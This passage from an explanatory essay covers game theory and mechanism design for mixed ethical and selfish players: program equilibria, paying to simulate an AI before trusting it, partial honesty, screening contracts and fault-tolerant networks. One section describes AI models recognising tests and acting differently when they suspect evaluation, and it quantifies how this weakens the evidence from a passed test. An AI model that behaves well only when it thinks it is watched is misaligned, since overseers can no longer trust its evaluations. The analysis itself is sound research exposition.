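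Groups of three or more are harder. With three players, if each program runs both of the others, every run starts almost two more on average, so the number of runs grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the chain of runs can go. These programs can sustain any achievable result that gives each player more than the others could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without the shared sequence, programs that run each other can't reach all the results that programs that compare each other's text exactly can.

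All of this holds even if the owners are selfish and know this about each other. Each owner needs to know only how the other's program will act. The programs behave like conditional ethical players because selfish owners do best by submitting such programs.

#### Committing a few lines at a time

Players can also commit step by step. In the talk mentioned earlier, Conitzer describes two owners who take turns adding the line "with probability 40%, cooperate" to their programs. If Blue refuses to continue after Red adds the first line, Blue gets at most 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 with the payoffs used here, compared with nearly 3 if both keep adding lines. After three lines each, both programs cooperate about 78% of the time. Neither owner has to take one large risk, but each must be able to verify the other's last line before adding the next.

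#### Verified conduct can still be selfish

A selfish player 2 who can show player 1 his program could submit one that passes 76% of the time and steals otherwise. Player 1 would still move aside, because doing so would be worth 3.04 points to her on average. He would average 1.48 points instead of the 1 he would get by always passing, and she would gain almost nothing by trusting him.

Whether this works depends on what player 1's simulation reveals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes simulations that reveal only the probabilities of a program's moves from those that reveal the move it will actually make. If player 1 knows the actual move, she moves aside only when the program is about to pass. Player 2 then averages 0.76, so he does better to pass every time.

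### Paying to check

Running another player's program may be expensive. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 and could let a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company share a profit of $50,000. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out whether it will cooperate.

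Without simulation, the company would probably defect, so Alice keeps her money in the bank. With simulation, in one equilibrium, the company makes its AI defect only 7% of the time. Alice pays for the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

The parking game works the same way. Suppose player 2 is selfish, and player 1 can give up 0.3 points to learn what player 2's program will do.

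1. Player 2 gets 1 if his program passes, whether or not she checks. If it steals, he gets 3, but only when she moves aside without checking. He is therefore indifferent if she checks two thirds of the time.
2. Checking saves her 3 points whenever the program would have stolen, because she waits instead of losing the spot. It is worth exactly 0.3 to her if the program steals 10% of the time.
3. In equilibrium, she checks two thirds of the time and his program steals 10% of the time. She averages 3.6 points and he averages 1.

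If checking cost a tenth as much, she would still check two thirds of the time, but player 2's program would steal only 1% of the time. If checking cost more than 0.75, she would go back to waiting. Waiting also remains an equilibrium at any lower cost, because if she expects every program to steal, she gains nothing by paying to check.

Ethical players make little difference to the overall rate of theft. Suppose 60% of drivers are ethical and checking lowers player 1's payoff by 0.3. Selfish owners then make their programs steal 25% of the time, which keeps the overall rate at 10%. The rate falls below 10% only when more than 90% of drivers are ethical, and player 1 then stops checking altogether.

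Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can benefit both players in a broad class of trust games. But in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, it benefits only the player who simulates. In some other games, it lets the simulated player commit to a move that suits them and leaves the simulator worse off. Simulation can also leave both players worse off if they would have cooperated only in private.

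### Disclosing private information

Player 2 might prove a single fact about himself, such as his type, instead of showing a whole program. If proof is free and everyone can provide it, ethical drivers will do so, and player 1 can conclude that anyone who stays silent is selfish. Economists call this unravelling, because player 1 learns player 2's type whether or not he discloses it.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews reasons why it can fail, including doubt about whether a player can provide proof. Suppose 80% of drivers are ethical but only half of those can prove it. A silent driver is then ethical with probability 40/60, or 67%, so player 1 waits. If no driver could prove its type, player 1 would trust them all, because 80% are ethical. The possibility of proof raises player 1's average payoff from 3.2 to 3.4, but ethical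 drivers who can't prove their type get 0 instead of 1.

Proof may also reveal more than a player wants to share. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, two countries are close to war over territory, and one of them doesn't know how strong the other's army is. A strong country could avoid war by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack. It may therefore keep them out and fight.

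DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each player submits a program that reveals private information only to programs that will do the same and will act as agreed. The strong country's program would open its bases only to a program committed not to attack the weak point. In their model, such programs can achieve any feasible result that gives each type of player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's copying program to implement this without the programs running each other forever.

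### Why this is hard for today's AI systems

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack these abilities and offer their model as an ideal to work towards. An AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers set by training, and reading them doesn't tell player 1 whether the model will steal her spot. Companies may also refuse to publish them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes schemes that require players to reveal source code as potentially impractical. A model's written instructions are easier to share, but Vaid's experiments showed how much one sentence in them can change its behaviour.

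Player 1 could instead run the model in a test, as Alice does. However, Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI can't find out it is being simulated, or can't react if it does. This is doubtful for current models. The AI company Anthropic found signs in 43% of its automated audit transcripts that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

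A passed test is weaker evidence that a model is ethical if the model might behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose 60% of driving programs are ethical, and the selfish ones pass whenever they recognise a test and steal otherwise. If the selfish programs recognise 90% of tests, a passed test raises the probability that a program is ethical only from 60% to 62.5%. The probability reaches player 1's threshold of 75% only if the selfish programs fail to recognise at least half of the tests.

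Committing an AI driver to a move may be more practical than verifying its model. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are short programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The driver could hand control of its next move to a program of a few lines that makes the car pass if the one in front moves aside. Player 1 could read those lines without understanding the model at all, but she would still have to be at least 75% sure that they controlled the car.

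## Can rules be designed for a mix of ethical and selfish players?

Player 1 can't change the parking game, but a town council could. If the council fined thieves more than 2 points, even selfish drivers would pass, and player 1 would no longer need to know who was ethical. But a fine only works if someone sees the theft. Often only the players know the relevant facts, so whoever makes the rules has to ask them, without knowing who will answer honestly.

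### One honest person among three

Suppose the council is going to build a parking bay at site A, B or C for three neighbours, Ann, Bob and Cal. The neighbours know one another's preferences, but the council doesn't. It wants the site that at least two of them like best, or A if they all have different favourites. There are two possible situations, with each person's sites in order of preference:

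| | Ann | Bob | Cal | Site the council wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation 1** | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, B, A | A |
| **Situation 2** | A, B, C | B, C, A | B, C, A | B |

The council needs a mechanism, which is a set of messages each neighbour can send and a rule for choosing a site based on those messages. A mechanism implements the council's aim if, in every situation, it has at least one Nash equilibrium and all its equilibria lead to a site the council wants.

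If the neighbours are all selfish, no mechanism can do this. Suppose some mechanism has an equilibrium in situation 1 that leads to A. Then no neighbour can get a site they like better than A by sending a different message. In situation 2, Cal prefers B to C, but he already preferred both to A. Nobody has a new reason to change their message, so the same messages remain an equilibrium and lead to A again, although the council now wants B.

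The economist Eric Maskin proved that this problem is general. A mechanism can implement an aim only if the aim satisfies monotonicity, which means that if the rule-maker wants an outcome in one situation but not in another, someone must prefer some alternative to it in the second situation but not in the first. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) explains that, for three or more people, monotonicity is enough if the aim also satisfies a condition Maskin called no veto power, which requires the rule-maker to choose any outcome that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first. The council's aim satisfies no veto power but not monotonicity.

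In *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, Dutta and Sen (2011) call a person partially honest if she lies when lying gets her a better outcome but otherwise prefers to tell the truth. They proved that if there are at least three people and at least one is partially honest, a mechanism can implement any aim that satisfies the no-veto-power condition, even if the aim violates monotonicity, which is otherwise necessary.

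In their mechanism, each neighbour reports the situation, names a site and gives a whole number.

1. If at least two neighbours report the same situation and name the same site, and the council wants that site in that situation, the council builds there.
2. Otherwise, the neighbour with the highest number gets the site they named.

Suppose the three players are in situation 2, but all of them report situation 1 and name A. If everyone is selfish, this is an equilibrium. Bob and Cal both prefer B, but neither can change the result alone, because the other two would still agree.

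If Ann is partially honest, she prefers to report situation 2 truthfully, because the bay will still go to A, her favourite site, and her payoff won't fall. The unanimous lie is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Once she tells the truth, only Bob and Cal's agreement keeps the bay at A, and either of them can break it for selfish reasons by naming B with a high number.

The argument works equally well if Bob or Cal is the honest one, so the council doesn't need to know who is honest, or even be sure that anyone is. Suppose Ann and Bob are selfish, and there is only a 1% chance that Cal is partially honest. If Ann and Bob plan to lie, and Cal plans to lie unless he is honest, Bob can improve his chances without risk by naming B with a high number. He gets B if Cal tells the truth, and otherwise Cal and Ann still agree, so the outcome doesn't change.

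An ethical player 2 in the parking game gives up 2 points by passing. Partially honest people never give up anything, which is why so few of them are enough here. But partial honesty wouldn't help player 1, because a driver who behaves well only when it requires no sacrifice would steal her spot.

### Weaknesses of these mechanisms

Under the second rule, the neighbours compete to name the highest number. There is no highest number, so no choice is best. Critics object to mechanisms that remove bad equilibria in this way.

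Dutta and Sen avoid the contest when everyone is partially honest and the rule-maker can take away one person's share without affecting another's. Suppose three people are dividing some goods, and each reports the situation. If all three agree, they get the intended division. If one disagrees with the other two, that person gets the share they would have got by agreeing, and the other two get nothing. If all three reports differ, nobody gets anything. No one's report affects their own share, so partially honest people tell the truth whatever the others do. Selfish people would have no reason to prefer telling the truth or lying.

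This design is fragile in another way. One spiteful or confused person can leave the other two with nothing, without losing anything by it.

*Role of honesty in full implementation* (Matsushima, 2008) also finds that a slight dislike of pointless lying removes unwanted equilibria. Dutta and Sen describe another 2008 paper by Matsushima, in which everyone slightly dislikes lying and the rule-maker can impose small fines. With three or more people, repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies is then enough to reach the intended outcome.

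According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), some mechanisms with several stages can implement aims that violate monotonicity even without honest players, if players reason correctly at every stage.

Games with two players, such as the parking game, are harder because the rule-maker can't tell who lied if the two reports conflict. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) describes the known impossibility results for two people as very general. For example, when people may have any preferences, no mechanism for two selfish people can guarantee an efficient outcome unless one of them is a dictator. Dutta and Sen show that some fair aims become possible if one person is partially honest. With five options, for instance, a mechanism can exclude each person's two least favourite options and reach an efficient one among the rest.

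### Separate terms for honest people

A rule-maker may also try to sort people by their ethics. Alger and Renault (2006), in *Screening ethics when honest agents keep their word*, ask when this is worthwhile. In one of their examples, a customer hires a plumber, and only the plumber will find out during the work whether the job is easy or hard. An honest plumber who has signed a contract covering both cases will report truthfully which it is, while a dishonest one will report whichever pays more. But before signing, even an honest plumber will misrepresent her ethics to get better terms.

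Suppose x units of work are worth 4√x to the customer, and each unit costs the plumber 1 on an easy job and 2 on a hard one. Ideally, the plumber would do 4 units on an easy job and 1 on a hard one. The customer has three options.

The customer can trust everyone and pay exactly what the work costs the plumber. Honest plumbers then make no profit. Dishonest ones call every job hard, so when a job is easy they do one unit of work, charge 2, and make a profit of 1.

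Alternatively, the customer can treat everyone as dishonest. The customer then orders less work on hard jobs, so that plumbers gain less by pretending an easy job is hard, and pays a premium to anyone who admits that a job is easy. Everyone tells the truth, but the customer has to pay the premium to honest plumbers too.

Finally, the customer can offer a choice of two contracts, one of which rewards lying. Under that contract, a plumber who says the job is hard does 4 units of work and gets a price that is profitable only if the job is actually easy. A dishonest plumber with an easy job calls it hard and makes a good profit. An honest plumber would have to call an easy job easy, and the contract pays almost nothing for that, so she gains nothing by choosing it.

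These are the customer's average payoffs when the terms of each option are the best possible:

| | Trust everyone | Treat everyone as dishonest | Offer separate terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90% of plumbers honest, 80% of jobs easy** | 3.44 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| **90% honest, 40% easy** | 2.72 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| **40% honest, 80% easy** | 2.64 | 3.33 | Not possible |

Alger and Renault prove that the pattern is general. Separate terms are worthwhile only if most people are honest and the job is likely enough to be easy. If most people are dishonest, the customer would like to pay the dishonest plumbers less than the honest ones, but the dishonest plumbers would choose the honest plumbers' contract and lie.

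Honest plumbers do worse when more of their colleagues are honest. When 80% of jobs are easy and 40% of plumbers are honest, every plumber makes a profit of 0.11 on an easy job. When 90% of plumbers are honest, an honest plumber makes less than 0.01 and a dishonest one makes 0.67.

Alger and Renault themselves find the separate terms "a bit unsettling". An honest plumber who chose the contract meant for liars would promise to do more work on hard jobs than on easy ones. If the customer thought an honest plumber might have signed it, both would want to renegotiate.

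#### Honest always, or only if others are

The plumbers in this example are honest only after they have signed. If they were unconditionally honest, they would also admit to being honest, and the customer could pay them only their costs and pay a premium only to dishonest plumbers. A rule-maker can therefore take advantage of people who are unconditionally honest.

Conditional honesty limits the use of separate terms for honest and dishonest people. In Alger and Renault (2006), *Screening Ethics When Honest Agents Care About Fairness*, honest people tell the truth only if it is unlikely enough that someone who gets the same terms has lied. Separate terms that rely on dishonest people always lying could therefore make honest people stop telling the truth. If honest people are even slightly intolerant of others' lies, the rule-maker cannot avoid paying them extra while giving dishonest people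 a full incentive to tell the truth. Separate terms are never the best choice when there are only two kinds of job, but they sometimes are when there are three or more.

### Designs that tolerate a number of bad players

The customer assumes that a dishonest plumber at least wants money. Engineers who design computer networks have to allow for participants that are broken or malicious and may do anything at all. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, divide the computers in a network into three types:

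- Byzantine computers may behave in any way, because they are faulty, hacked or hostile.
- Altruistic computers follow the agreed procedure exactly, even when they could gain by departing from it.
- Rational computers depart from the procedure if and only if they gain by it.

Aiyer and colleagues built a service in which people back up their files on each other's computers. They designed it to work in a network of n computers as long as at most (n − 2)/3 are Byzantine, even if all the others are selfish, so a network of 50 can tolerate 16 Byzantine computers.

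The service makes cooperation worthwhile in several ways. If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data under its signature, the two messages together prove its misconduct. Silence is harder to prove, so the other computers stop serving one that fails to reply. Where the procedure lets a computer choose between a helpful and an unhelpful message, Aiyer and colleagues design both to use the same amount of resources, so a selfish computer gains nothing by sending the unhelpful one.

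They assume that a selfish computer follows the procedure when it has nothing to gain by departing from it, because departing takes effort. This is much like Dutta and Sen's partial honesty, except that the motive is saving effort rather than being honest. They also assume that a trusted authority controls who joins, so that nobody can pose as dozens of members, and that selfish computers don't collude. They count any that do as Byzantine.

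#### Coalitions and faulty players

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, allow for collusion directly. They define three properties that a combination of strategies can have:

- It is k-resilient if no member of a group of up to k players can gain when the group changes its strategies together.
- It is t-immune if no player who follows their strategy ends up worse off when up to t others do something else, whatever that is.
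- It is (k, t)-robust if no member of a group of up to k players can gain by departing from it, even when up to t other players behave arbitrarily.

A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient, but it may not be immune at all. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of a group at a bargaining table. Everyone gets 2 if they all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, but if one person leaves by mistake, everyone who stays gets 0 instead of 2.

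Moving aside and passing in the parking game is fragile in the same way, even if player 2 is ethical and would never choose to steal. It isn't 1-immune, because player 1 gets 0 if player 2 does steal. Waiting is the only choice that protects player 1 from anything player 2 might do.

Robust equilibria don't exist in every game, but they are often possible with the help of a trusted mediator, who collects the players' private information and advises each of them what to do. Halpern reports when the players can manage without one. If a mediator could achieve a (k, t)-robust result among n players, and

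n > 3k + 3t,

the players can achieve the same result by exchanging messages among themselves. They don't need to know anything about each other's payoffs. Ten players can do this if up to two may collude and one may be faulty. With nine players, it is not possible in general without knowing the payoffs.

In this approach, ethical players can count as faulty. In the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared nothing, and the top 1% of hosts provided nearly half of all responses. Abraham and colleagues suggest that such people may enjoy providing files for everyone else. A designer who expects selfish users has to include these generous ones among the t players whose behaviour is unpredictable.

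### Prior or bound?

Abraham and colleagues point out that one can also describe immunity using a move by nature, which picks up to t players and changes their payoffs in any way. This resembles Harsanyi's construction without the probabilities, so the designer needs only an upper limit on the number of bad players. The customer who hires a plumber needs a prior, because the best contract depends on the share of honest plumbers. Dutta and Sen's mechanism requires neither an upper limit nor a prior, only some chance that one person is honest.

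The customer's prior about how many plumbers are honest can be wrong. In the example where 80% of jobs are easy, the separate terms designed for the case where 90% of plumbers are honest give the customer 3.50 if that share is right, but 3.06 if only 40% are honest. The contract that treats everyone as dishonest gives 3.33 in both cases. A customer who is unsure of the share might reasonably choose that contract, giving up a possible gain of 0.17 to avoid a possible loss of 0.27.

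A bound can make players too cautious. If player 1 wants protection against one bad driver, she will always wait, even if 99% of drivers are ethical and moving aside would give her 3.96 points on average instead of 3.

Choosing a bound also requires some idea of how likely each player is to be Byzantine. Suppose each of the 50 computers in the backup service is Byzantine with probability 10%, independently of the others. The chance that more than 16 are Byzantine is about four in a million. If the probability is 30%, the chance is almost a third. The bound is also less safe if the computers all run the same software, because they may all go wrong together, like cars that run the same AI model.

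### Can incentives weaken ethical conduct?

Each of these designs treats people's ethics as fixed. A common objection is that rules made for selfish people can make ethical people behave worse.

Suppose the council fines drivers only 1 point for stealing a spot. Selfish drivers still steal, because they get 2 after the fine and only 1 by passing. But some ethical drivers might now regard the fine as the price of the spot and start stealing too. If 80% of drivers were ethical before the fine and just one in sixteen of them change their minds, the share who pass falls to 75%. If any more do so, player 1 stops moving aside. A weak fine is therefore riskier here than one of more than 2 points, which would make even drivers who think of it as a price prefer to pass.

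Rules designed for selfish people can work badly in a mixed group. In a series of experiments reported in *Fairness, Incentives, and Contractual Incompleteness*, Fehr, Klein and Schmidt found that when some people cared about fairness, the incentive contracts that are best when everyone is selfish did worse than contracts that would fail if everyone were selfish.

Employers who rely on fines may get less work than those who promise a bonus, even if fines don't change anyone's ethics, simply because fines make no use of people's fairness. Suppose an employer promises a voluntary bonus of 5 for work that costs the employee 2. Selfish employers wouldn't pay the bonus, so if every employer were selfish, nobody would do the work. If at least 40% of employers keep such promises, the work is worthwhile. To show that incentives weaken ethics, an experiment would have to find that the same people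 behave worse after someone introduces the incentive.

There is also evidence that controls restrain some people but are unnecessary for others. Alger and Renault cite a study by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues of a firm that led employees to believe it had relaxed its monitoring, while secretly keeping it high. Some employees shirked more, but others did not. If monitoring had mainly suppressed people's sense of duty, we would expect them to shirk less once they thought it had been relaxed. The employees who shirked more had apparently been working because the firm was watching. The study doesn't settle whether the others would have been even more conscientious if the firm had never monitored them, since a sense of duty weakened by monitoring might not return as soon as the monitoring seemed to stop.
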